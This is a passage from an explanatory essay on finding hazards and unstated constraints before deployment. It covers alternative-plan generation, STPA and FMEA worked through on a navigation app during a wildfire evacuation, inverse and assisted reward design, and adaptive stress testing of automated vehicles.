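Crozier also found that the number and quality of the solutions depended heavily on the search method. Standard hop-skip-jump penalizes the lines that earlier plans used, so it tends to switch lines off. Operators usually prefer a well-connected grid because it has spare paths if a line fails. Crozier therefore also tried rewarding plans that switched on lines the previous plan had left off.

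### Differences that people care about

Plans can also differ in ways that don't matter to anyone. Three plans for a convoy could use entirely different routes but all have it arrive at night, when nobody at the camp can unload the trucks. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that modelers usually decide how plans should differ without asking the people affected. The plans may then reflect those people's interests only by accident.

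Their own method starts with interviews. They applied it to the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, whose campus uses as much energy as about 12,000 households. They asked 16 people, including university managers, students, staff and a member of a climate group, what mattered to them, and turned the answers into 11 measures. Some were standard, such as investment costs, but an energy modeler might not have thought to vary others, such as the space that equipment would take up on campus and the number of truck deliveries per year.

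For most measures, the researchers could identify which technologies raised the measure most and which kept it low. The computer then pushed the use of each group as high and as low as the cost margin allowed, producing 691 alternatives. In a second round of interviews, the researchers asked about people's preferences and used the answers to score every alternative.

The computer varies the plans along concerns that people raised in the interviews. This makes it more likely that the plans differ in ways people care about, but it may be less useful for finding a constraint nobody has named. The scoring formula also includes only the 11 measures, so an alternative could violate an unnamed constraint and still rank first. A person might notice the problem by looking at the plan, but nobody is going to study 691 plans closely. Bergup and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study found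 a large set of alternatives hard to interpret.

A designer looking for variables missing from the objective could combine the two approaches, generating some plans around the concerns people have named and others that are as different as possible, and then have people look closely at a handful of them. In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) present experimental evidence that people working with a computer make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see similar ones.

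### When planners notice constraints

Showing people plans also makes sense because planners often don't fully understand a problem until they start solving it. *Problem Formulation and Solution Mechanisms* (Gralla, Goentzel and Fine, 2016) studies this in humanitarian transport planning. Gralla's doctoral thesis, *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning* (2012), describes the fieldwork in detail.

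Gralla observed ten teams of about ten experienced logisticians in training exercises run by the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. Each exercise simulated the response to an earthquake in a fictional country and ran day and night for six days. She played an aid worker in some of the meetings. The rest of the time, she took notes on what the teams said and did, and wore a red ribbon to show that they should ignore her. On the fourth day, each team received about 100 requests to move cargo, along with a fleet of trucks and helicopters, and had to plan a week of deliveries.

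The teams revised their understanding of the problem as they worked on it. They sorted some cargo, planned a few trips, noticed a difficulty and changed their view of what they had to do. For example, Gralla saw seven teams realize that much of the cargo would have to change vehicles on the way, from a large truck to a smaller one and then to a helicopter. One team discovered the need for a transfer by following a single shipment through the network. Six teams noticed that some helicopters would be idle for the first few days because no cargo could reach them that soon, which led to a new goal of keeping the helicopters supplied.

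Gralla writes that a team could in theory understand the whole problem before starting to solve it, but that this would be extremely difficult in practice. Some difficulties became clear only after the team had made earlier decisions and seen where they led. An interviewer who asks planners for their constraints before there is a plan may therefore be too early. Even a poor draft gives planners something to work through, and following one truck from the port to the camp will probably reveal more than glancing at a map of the route.

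The study has an important limitation as evidence about finding hidden constraints, because the teams' data included the physical constraints from the start and these never changed. The teams had to understand those constraints, but nobody had to discover a weak bridge that was missing from the map. The goals are better evidence, because the exercise left them unclear and the teams worked them out as they planned. Gralla also had no reliable way to measure how good each team's plan was, so we can't tell from the study whether noticing more constraints led to better deliveries.

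The teams might also have benefited from computer-generated alternatives. They mostly built their plans by choosing whatever seemed best at each step. Gralla and colleagues found that a team's current understanding of the problem limited the solutions it looked for. A computer could show a team complete plans that it would not have considered.

None of these studies tests whether generating alternatives helps people find a catastrophic constraint that nobody has named. Researchers could test this by removing a lethal constraint, such as a bridge's weight limit, from a model and recruiting planners who know the area. One group would see only the best plan, another would see it with several near copies, and a third would see it with very different alternatives. They could then count how many planners in each group mentioned the bridge and how many rejected a safe plan for no good reason.

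## Structured hazard analysis before deployment

A local planner who looks at a convoy's route might overlook the weak bridge. Safety engineers try to rely less on luck by dividing a system into pieces and asking a fixed set of questions about each piece, even those nobody is worried about. Most of their methods began in aerospace and the chemical industry, but designers can also use them on a route-planning system.

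### Broken parts and guide words

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists every component of a system, or every step of a process, and asks how each could fail, why, and what would happen next. For a navigation app, the list would include the phone's GPS receiver, the road database and the traffic feed. If the traffic feed stops, the planner relies on old travel times and sends drivers into a jam, so the team might add an alarm that goes off when the feed stops.

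FMEA is badly suited to the invented commute, in which an evacuation empties the back road and makes it look fast. FMEA looks for component failures, and no component fails on the day of the fire. The phones report their speeds accurately, the feed delivers the reports, and the planner adds up the minutes correctly.

The usual scoring system also underrates rare catastrophes. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings into a *risk priority number*. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, teams then choose a cut-off and treat the failures above it as high-risk. A failure with the lowest rating for occurrence can score at most 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 out of 1,000, however many people it kills.

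*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a less extreme case in practice, at a British radiotherapy center. Coaching a patient's breathing when the patient didn't need it had a severity of 5 but received the top score, 400. Overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 but scored only 360, because staff thought it happened less often. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object to multiplying the ratings at all. The ratings only rank failures, and a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, so their product has no clear meaning.

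A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from a deviation. The team picks a flow in the system, states what it should be, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". In a chemical plant, the flow might be coolant in a pipe, and "no coolant" would lead the team to discuss blocked valves and empty tanks. In a navigation app, it might be the speed reports from phones, and "late" would lead the team to consider that the planner may be using traffic data that is twenty minutes old.

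The hazards a team finds depend a lot on what it counts as a flow. Software engineers considering "fewer speed reports" will probably discuss weak phone signals. But if they also treat the cars as a flow and consider "fewer cars", they have to explain why a road would be empty, and somebody may mention an evacuation.

### STPA and the evacuated road

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which the parts work but interact badly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company near the coast of Washington state that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, and the device disabled them as designed. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow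 trucks arrived.

STPA has four steps, which a team could apply to a navigation app as follows.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent:

- L-1: Someone dies or is injured.
- L-2: A vehicle is damaged.
- L-3: Emergency services can't do their work.

It then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough:

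- H-1: A car following the app is exposed to heat, smoke, deep water or a drop that its occupants may not survive. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: Cars following the app block a road that evacuees or emergency crews need. [L-1, L-3]
- H-3: A driver in danger has no usable route out. [L-1]

A fire in the canyon is not a hazard in this sense, because the app's designers can't control it, though they have some control over whether the app sends a car there. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it is too vague to guide the later steps. But a team that names specific conditions can leave one out, as H-1 leaves out toxic gas. It helps to name what would injure people instead of every possible cause. "A drop", for instance, covers a collapsed bridge, a sinkhole and a washed-out road.

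For each hazard, the team can write a constraint on the whole system that rules it out, such as "a car following the app must not be exposed to heat, smoke, deep water or a drop". The team can add a second constraint for when the first is violated, requiring the app to detect the exposure and help the driver leave.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. A table can hold the same content:

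| Controller | What it does | What it controls | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police and fire officials | Close roads, order evacuations | Residents and drivers | Reports from crews in the field |
| Map editors | Mark roads as closed | The planner's map | Reports from users and the city |
| Route planner | Tells the driver which road to take | The driver's route | Positions and speeds of phones |
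| Driver | Steers and brakes | The car | The view of the road |

Each controller also has a *process model*, its beliefs about what it controls. The planner's process model contains each road's length and driving time, and whether the road is open.

The table shows that officials order evacuations, but the planner receives information only about phones and closed roads. In Los Angeles in 2017, nobody sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone, and a reviewer with this table could have asked why not. The fire itself is harder to find in the table because, as Leveson and Thomas note, a control structure doesn't usually show purely physical relationships, such as the spread of fire.

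**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each instruction that a controller can give, the team considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the planner's instruction to take road R, the results might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The planner offers no route when the driver is in an evacuation zone. [H-3] |
| Given | The planner directs a driver onto R when a fire is burning beside it. [H-1] |
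| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner directs a driver away from R after the last turning before the fire. [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner keeps sending commuters down R when evacuees need the road. [H-2] |

Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. A team can still miss unsafe control actions, because it has to fill in the circumstances after the word "when". A team that has never thought about fire could write "when R is closed" and move on. Requiring every entry to include a circumstance at least forces the team to look for one.

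This step can also expose dangers in actions that designers consider safe. Stopping is an obvious response to trouble for a robotaxi, but a team that has to say when stopping would cause harm might think of a car blocking the last open lane of a flooded street.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The team now takes an unsafe control action and works backward to its causes. Why would the planner send a driver onto R when a fire is burning beside it? The handbook lists general types of cause, and for the app they might include these:

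- A server fails, and the phone keeps using a route from before the fire.
- The planner receives a fire report but adds only ten minutes to the route.
- A closure report arrives forty minutes late.
- The planner has no source of information about fires.
- The phones send correct but misleading information.

The evacuated road appears with the last of these. The team has to explain how correct information could lead the planner to the wrong belief:

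1. A fire is burning beside R, and the residents have left.
2. The few phones still on R report, correctly, that they are moving at full speed.
3. The planner concludes that R is open and fast.
4. It tells the driver to take R.

The handbook has a similar example from aviation in which no part fails. An aircraft's wheels lock while it is still sliding along the runway, so the wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero, and the braking computer could treat the aircraft as stopped. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a similar error in a spacecraft. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer registers the vibration as a touchdown and switches off the thrusters while the spacecraft is still in the air.

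A team can also run this step in reverse by asking, for each piece of information, when it could be true but misleading. Light traffic, for example, might be due to a gas leak, an armed standoff or a missing bridge farther along. The team would then find dangers it had not written down in step 3.

Finally, the team writes constraints that would prevent the scenario:

- C-1: The planner must not direct a driver onto a road that is beside a fire or, unless the driver is leaving, in an evacuation zone.
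- C-2: Evacuation boundaries must reach the planner within five minutes of the order.
- C-3: The planner must not treat a sudden drop in traffic as a sign that a road is fast until another source confirms that the road is open.

C-1 is useless without the data in C-2. C-3 is probably the most valuable, because it also applies when the cause is a gas leak, or when officials haven't yet ordered anyone to leave. Its drawback is that the planner would also avoid some good roads, such as streets that empty suddenly after a football match.

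Finding the scenarios still takes imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Negating each goal

Software engineers have a related method called *obstacle analysis*. As van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, observe, the first draft of a system's goals tends to be too ideal. They therefore take each goal, negate it, and ask what could make the negation true. If G is a goal and D is everything the engineers know about the setting, then O is an obstacle to G when

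O and D together imply that G fails, and

O and D do not contradict each other.

The second condition rules out obstacles that could never occur.

Their example is an aircraft's reverse thrust, which slows it after landing and is dangerous in the air. The goal is for reverse thrust to be available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software can't detect this directly, so it assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The engineers negate that assumption to get the case where the aircraft is moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning. Wheels turn only if they are out, are not blocked and are not sliding on a film of water, so a failure of any of these three conditions is an obstacle to the goal. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident caused by the third obstacle. An aircraft's wheels slid on a wet runway, so the software did not register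 the landing. The pilots could not activate reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the runway into a small hill.

A route planner relies on a similar assumption, that a road with fast traffic is fit to drive on. The negation is that a road has fast traffic but is unfit to drive on. Anyone who knows that evacuations empty roads and that the remaining cars move quickly can name an evacuation as an obstacle. The assumption is a better starting point than a broad goal like "drivers arrive safely", which has so many obstacles that the team might never get to this one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier similarly recommend starting with goals that are specific enough to assign to a single person, device or program.

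The method counts a set of obstacles as complete if, given what the engineers believe, the goal must hold whenever none of the obstacles occurs. The three aircraft obstacles pass this test only if the engineers also believe that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning, and the set passes even if that belief is wrong. McCarthy had the same difficulty with his rowboat, which can cross the river unless something prevents it.

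Engineers can also use a list of informal prompts. If a program has to monitor something, for example, they consider whether the information might be unavailable, late, out of date, corrupted or mixed up with something else. These prompts are good at finding missing values but less useful for finding an absent variable, because no program is monitoring it.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier applied the method to London's ambulance dispatch system, which had two major failures in late 1992. The obstacles they identified covered the problems that had occurred and many others that had not. This is encouraging, but they did the analysis after investigators had published an account of the failures, so it doesn't show that a team would have found the same obstacles in advance.

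One obstacle was that crews could get lost in unfamiliar territory. The older dispatch system sent ambulances only to incidents in their own area of the city. The system that failed dropped this rule and assigned ambulances across the whole city, and the redesigned system restored the rule. The rule looks needless to a designer who wants the nearest ambulance to respond, because distances don't reflect how well crews know their own streets. Before removing an old rule, a designer should ask what would go wrong without it.

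Once engineers have found an obstacle, they can remove it, make it less likely or limit the damage. In the ambulance system, crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned. The paper suggests leaving the incident's location off the printed order, so that only the terminal in the assigned ambulance would show it. But this would be risky if the terminals often broke down. Crews could instead report the switch by radio, or choose the vehicle themselves.

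### Known and unknown scenarios in automated driving

The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise without a fault, when a car does what its designers specified but lacks some ability that a situation requires. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electronics.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

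| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car handles these, and engineers can test them | Engineers change the car or restrict where it drives |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered these, but they do no harm | Engineers have to find these |

A *triggering condition* is a specific circumstance that sets off hazardous behavior by exposing a weakness in the system. Low sun, for example, might keep a car from detecting a pedestrian. In San Antonio, the triggering condition was probably deep water on a fast road, and the weakness was software that slowed the car instead of stopping it or turning it away. Engineers who record only "flood" could test the car in a shallow puddle at 15 mph and wrongly conclude that it handles floods.

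Engineers analyze the design to find its weaknesses and the conditions that might expose them, then fix the car or restrict its use and test it under those conditions. They also drive long distances or run varied simulations to find hazardous scenarios that nobody predicted. Nobody can show that every hazardous scenario has been found, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Estimating how many hazards the team has missed helps make that argument.

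A scenario may be unknown to the developer but familiar to people who live or work nearby. Asking the county about such hazards costs less than driving another million miles to find them.

### Imagining that the project has failed

All these methods require a description of the system and a fair amount of time, but a *premortem* needs neither. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then goes around the room, taking one reason from each person per round, until nobody has a new one. The team uses the list to improve the plan.

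Having participants write alone first keeps the most senior person from setting the direction. The exercise also makes it easier for someone with doubts to speak up, because finding faults is the task.

The wording of the imagined failure affects which causes the team considers. If the leader of a navigation project says only that forty drivers have died while following the app, the team has to supply possible causes and may think of some the leader hasn't. Everyone will write about wildfires if the leader says that the app sent the drivers into one.

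Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. He was citing *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, varying whether an event was in the past or future and whether its outcome was certain. They examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, but not whether the reasons were correct. The reasons differed when people treated the outcome as certain, not when they placed it in the past. The participants were not teams planning a project.

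So the 30% figure doesn't show that a premortem finds 30% more real hazards. A longer list may still be more likely to include the important hazard, and the exercise takes less than an hour. The part worth keeping seems to be telling people that the app *has* killed someone, instead of asking whether it might.

### How many hazards the methods find

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are two of the method's main proponents, and they cite presentations at STPA workshops as evidence.

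Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) provide a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using STPA on one, FMEA on another and fault tree analysis on the third. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backward from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote, such as a rule about when a train door must stay closed.

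| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average share of types of requirement found | Average time in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so the extra time doesn't fully explain the additional requirements. STPA was still the slowest method, which contradicts the handbook's claim about effort, at least for beginners.

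The shares in the first column add up to 100%. The sum would be higher if the researchers had counted a requirement found by two methods only once in the total. Either the methods never found the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately, so these figures can't show how much a second method adds. Only one group used each method on each system, and the count treats a trivial requirement the same as one that prevents a crash.

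Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared the risks that two methods found in a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They ran two workshops on the same day. One team used a version of FMEA for healthcare, and the other used SWIFT, structured brainstorming in which facilitators ask "what if" about each step. The FMEA team found 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT team found 61 in two. Fewer than half of the risks on each list matched a risk on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that the service had found earlier through incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

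The two lists also differed in how many risks they had at each step. SWIFT produced 16 risks for the first step, getting the list of patients, and 5 for the last, concluding the appointment. FMEA produced 8 for the first and 12 for the last. The SWIFT team may have had less time for the later steps. A designer with limited workshop time could start each session at a different step, so that the later steps also get fresh attention.

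Deciding which risks appear on both teams' lists takes judgment, and two researchers who compared the lists independently reached only moderate agreement. For example, one team had written that a patient might be unaware of an invitation, while the other had split this into two risks depending on who sent it.

A long list of hazards can also omit a common one. Shebl and colleagues compared the work of two FMEA teams with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had studied how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They had listed the type of problem involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff never gave. This was the most frequently reported problem, and neither team had listed it. The omission is more like a missing variable than a wrong estimate. Missed doses were easy to overlook because the teams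 had examined the steps that staff carried out.

### Who is in the room

Skeptics can reasonably say that these methods mostly organize what the participants already know. If none of them knows that fires empty roads, the prompt about misleading information won't lead them to that hazard. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Shebl and others in which two teams used FMEA on the same process. The teams mapped the process similarly, but only a few risks appeared on both lists.

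Participants also disagree about the risks they do find. At the British radiotherapy center, staff individually rated 34 possible failures. For half of them, the ratings for severity, frequency or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. If one person thinks a failure is nearly harmless and another thinks it is disastrous, averaging their ratings hides a disagreement that at least one of them should explain. The staff instead discussed those failures in a meeting, where they also removed two from the list and added four.

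One remedy is a more varied team. When Shebl and colleagues showed their teams' results to other hospital staff, only three replied, but one named important omissions, including checks for allergies and recording a patient's weight. Variety in job titles may not be enough. The two London workshops each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, yet they produced largely different lists. The teams also used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the people. Running two small teams separately and combining their lists is probably better than putting everyone in one room. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods, but 49 of the 62 studies in the radiation therapy review used only one. A language model could cheaply serve as one more participant.

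Teams can also read incident records before they meet. Shebl's teams would almost certainly have added missed doses if they had seen the hospitals' own reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic that made this routine. Its staff filed 304 reports in about 15 months. All six reports of harmful events were relevant to the clinic's FMEA, and so were 31 of the 32 near misses. The near misses gave the team about five times as many serious cases to learn from as the harmful events did.

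Incident records are weaker evidence about catastrophes. In Shebl's comparison, the incidents that matched the teams' predictions had caused minor harm at most, so a team that relied only on such records would prepare for more incidents of that kind. Designers of a new system have no incidents of their own to study, but they can learn from those of other systems. The designers of an app that has never operated in fire-prone areas can study what happened in Los Angeles, and a robotaxi company can read about drivers who drowned in their cars.

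Local responders are the best source for hazards specific to a place. A fire captain knows which canyons burn and which roads residents use to escape. But the captain may not know that a route planner treats an empty road as a fast one, and the engineer who knows this may never have seen an evacuation. Separate interviews could miss the danger, because each person knows only half of it and has no reason to think that half important. The designer should interview them together, go through the planner's inputs one at a time, and ask the captain when each would be wrong or misleading.

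## Searching for environments where the objective fails

When a fire captain and an engineer go through a planner's inputs together, they can discuss only the situations that one of them thinks of. A computer can test the planner in thousands of simulated situations, or *environments*, and pick out a few where the planner's objective may be wrong, so that the designer only has to recognize a bad result.

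### The written reward as evidence

The idea grew out of work on how a robot should interpret an incomplete objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer named Alice whose robot has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behavior, favors short routes and penalizes grass. Once deployed, the robot comes to a field of lava. The formula has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight across.

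They propose that the robot treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, taking into account the maps she tested it on. None of those maps contained lava, so a formula with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same routes. Her choice of formula is therefore no evidence that she considers lava safe.

To make this precise, they assume that a designer is more likely to write a formula if it leads to good behavior in the training environment, as judged by the true reward *w*:

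P(written reward | *w*) = exp(β × *V*) / *Z*

*V* is the value, according to *w*, of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more skilled designer. *Z* is the total of exp(β × *V*) over all the formulas the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(*w* | written reward) is proportional to P(*w*) × exp(β × *V*) / *Z*

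No route on Alice's maps touches lava, so changing the lava weight in *w* changes neither *V* nor *Z*. The robot therefore remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, although it has learned that Alice dislikes grass.

### Cautious planning

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the way around takes 12. Each step costs 1 point, and the robot considers three equally likely values for a step on lava:

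| Route | If lava is worth −50 | If 0 | If +50 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lava | −106 | −6 | +94 | −6 | −106 |
| Around it | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

A robot that is uncertain about its objective still drives across the lava if it maximizes average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

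The same calculation would make the robot avoid a field of gold if Alice's maps had contained no gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest that the robot ask the designer about anything it is unsure of.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a robot can't tell whether a reward is bad without comparing it with something. Of several reference points tested, typical behavior from the training environment worked best. This choice makes sense on a map that is mostly dirt and grass, where the robot can usually find a familiar route, but it may not help in a town where every road has changed.

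In a harder experiment, the robot had no variable for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square of the map, and different terrains tended to produce different numbers. The robot still avoided lava more often than a robot that followed the formula literally, because lava's numbers were unlike those from dirt or grass. It did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it "target".

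So a cautious robot can avoid a hazard that nobody has named, provided its sensors register something unusual and its software doesn't discard the difference. The planner in the invented commute lacks this protection because its only feature is travel time in minutes. All 999 ordinary days support the conclusion that fewer minutes are better, so nothing in its data counts against choosing a 22-minute road over a 55-minute one.

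Even when the system has the right variable, the designer's formula may not show how much it matters. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking program. Alice adjusts its formula until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but forgets that she dislikes overnight flights. Her formula fits both a traveler who hates overnight flights and one who doesn't mind them. The program therefore asks her to choose between two formulas, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but when she chooses the $8 one, she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

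### Assisted reward design

The flight program's questions all concern one training environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) lets the computer choose a new environment for each question. Engineers usually write a reward function, test it until something goes wrong, revise it and test again. The method is meant to show the designer the useful failures before deployment.

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in a few starting environments.
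2. The computer calculates how likely each possible true reward is, given what the designer wrote.
3. It draws a set of candidate environments and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's revision in each one.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward function to work there.
5. The computer updates its probabilities and returns to step 3.

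The probabilities in step 2 come from the same formula as in the lava example, except that *V* is now a sum over all the environments the designer has considered. The update in step 5 is

new P(*w*) is proportional to old P(*w*) × P(revised reward | *w*, environments)

The designer can either write one reward function that works in every environment so far or write a separate one for the new environment. Earlier research found that writing separate reward functions is easier for designers.

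For step 3, the computer measures its uncertainty as entropy, *H*, and picks the environment *M* with the largest expected reduction:

gain(*M*) = *H*(now) − expected *H*(after the designer's revision for *M*)

In the commute example, suppose the computer considers two candidates for the true reward equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. One counts only minutes, and the other also has a large penalty for driving on burning roads. On an ordinary day, both lead to the main road, so the designer's revision can't distinguish between them and the gain is zero. On the day of the fire, one leads to the back road and the other to the main road. If the designer's revision reliably shows which route she wants, the gain is the full 1 bit. The computer therefore proposes the day of the fire, which the designer might never have thought of.

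The formula doesn't depend on how rare the fire is, but the computer first has to draw an environment with a fire as a candidate. He and Dragan drew 64 candidates at a time. If one environment in 1,000 contains a fire, a set of 64 includes one only about 6% of the time. A designer worried about rare hazards should therefore make unusual environments much more common in the simulator than they are in life.

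The method also finds failures only indirectly, by looking for environments where the remaining possible rewards recommend different actions. The current reward often fails in these environments. If every reward the computer considers makes the same mistake in an environment, the gain is zero and the designer never sees that environment.

### The driving experiments

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function weighed six features: the car's speed, its steering and acceleration effort, its lane position, and its distance from other cars, from obstacles and from the edges of the road. The simulator could place the cars and cones in about 274,000 ways during development and about 91,000 ways in a separate deployment set.

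They compared their method with two simpler ways to choose the next environment. One picked at random, and the other picked the environments in which cars and cones were closest to the automated car.

In the first experiment, a program played the designer, writing slightly faulty versions of a fixed true reward over nine rounds. He and Dragan then measured how far the car fell short of the best possible driving in 500 deployment environments. Their method did better than both baselines and better than using the designer's latest version as written. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars, a scene that the second baseline would have ranked low.

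The second experiment involved 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. After ten minutes to learn the features, the experts designed rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, speeding or leaving the road. Rewards designed with the researchers' method led to the fewest violations on average.

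The experts also rated the car's behavior in each proposed environment. In several of the scenes they rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules but had, for example, narrowly missed another car. A search only for rule violations would not have found these scenes. This is the study's best evidence that a person's reaction can reveal a constraint nobody has written down.

Neither experiment tests whether the method can find a variable missing from the reward formula. The deployment set contained the same cars and cones in a narrower range of positions, so the car never met anything new. The simulated designer's true reward used the same six features as its formulas. He and Dragan write that the method works best when the development environments include everything the system will meet later. They have no proof that it will find edge cases, and they consider getting realistic environments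 an open problem.

Revising a formula is also a lot of work. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead shows a person two routes and asks which is better. The program samples several reward functions that are still plausible, plans the best route for each, and picks the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It also changes the environment to make the comparison more informative, for example by turning grass into gravel. In tests, CRED learned people's preferences more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. A fire captain could answer such questions without understanding the formula, but couldn't say that both routes are deadly if the only options are one route or the other. A designer should add a "neither" option and ask anyone who chooses it why.

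### Searching for a defined failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator without asking anyone for a reaction. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a second program as an opponent. It controls disturbances such as wind, sensor errors and other vehicles, and learns by trial and error to make the system fail in the likeliest way:

maximize *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ)

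subject to the simulation ending in a state in *E*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance at each step, and *E* is the set of states that the tester has defined as failures. Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, a sensor error (1 in 100) occurs just as a pedestrian steps out (1 in 50), for a combined probability of 1 in 5,000. In the second, a pedestrian sprints into the road, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search should return the first because it is more likely.

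At the end of each run, the opponent gets a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing, so the opponent can learn even from runs without a failure. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers.

The method works only as well as the definition of *E*. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars and listed a tighter definition of the events as future work. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples of such events in driving. If *E* included only those, the Waymo that stopped in front of the water on Oak Street in San Francisco would not count as a failure, even though it blocked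 one of the last usable lanes. A designer who watched the scene in assisted reward design could have objected to the car's behavior.

Searching for the most likely failure also makes rare catastrophes harder to find. Lee and colleagues' formula treats all failures as equally bad, so a scraped bumper with a probability of 1 in 1,000 ranks above a deadly fire with a probability of 1 in a million. A tester can avoid this by including only fatal outcomes in *E*.

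Stress testing still has the big advantage that it can run all night without a person. It makes sense to use it for failures that designers can define, and to save people's time for scenes that break no rule but may still be wrong.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. A designer could likewise compare a route planner with the crude rule of always taking the main road. The search would look for a day when a driver following the planner would die but one following the rule would survive, such as the day of the fire.

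### A simulator without fire

Such a search can find the fire only if the simulator includes fires. He and Dragan's simulator could move cars and cones, so the search could never produce a flood. Tung and colleagues' program could vary wind strength in one task, object positions in another and terrain type in a third, but someone had chosen these variables in advance, and a longer search would not add new ones.

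Using a language model to write the environments doesn't necessarily remove this limit. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used one language model to generate obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and a second to critique them. If the robot crashed a lot or missed many of its targets, their software prompted for similar layouts, and otherwise for different ones. Before each simulation, a validator checked the layout against a fixed list of fields, such as the position and size of each obstacle, and reported an error if the model had added a field that wasn't on the list.

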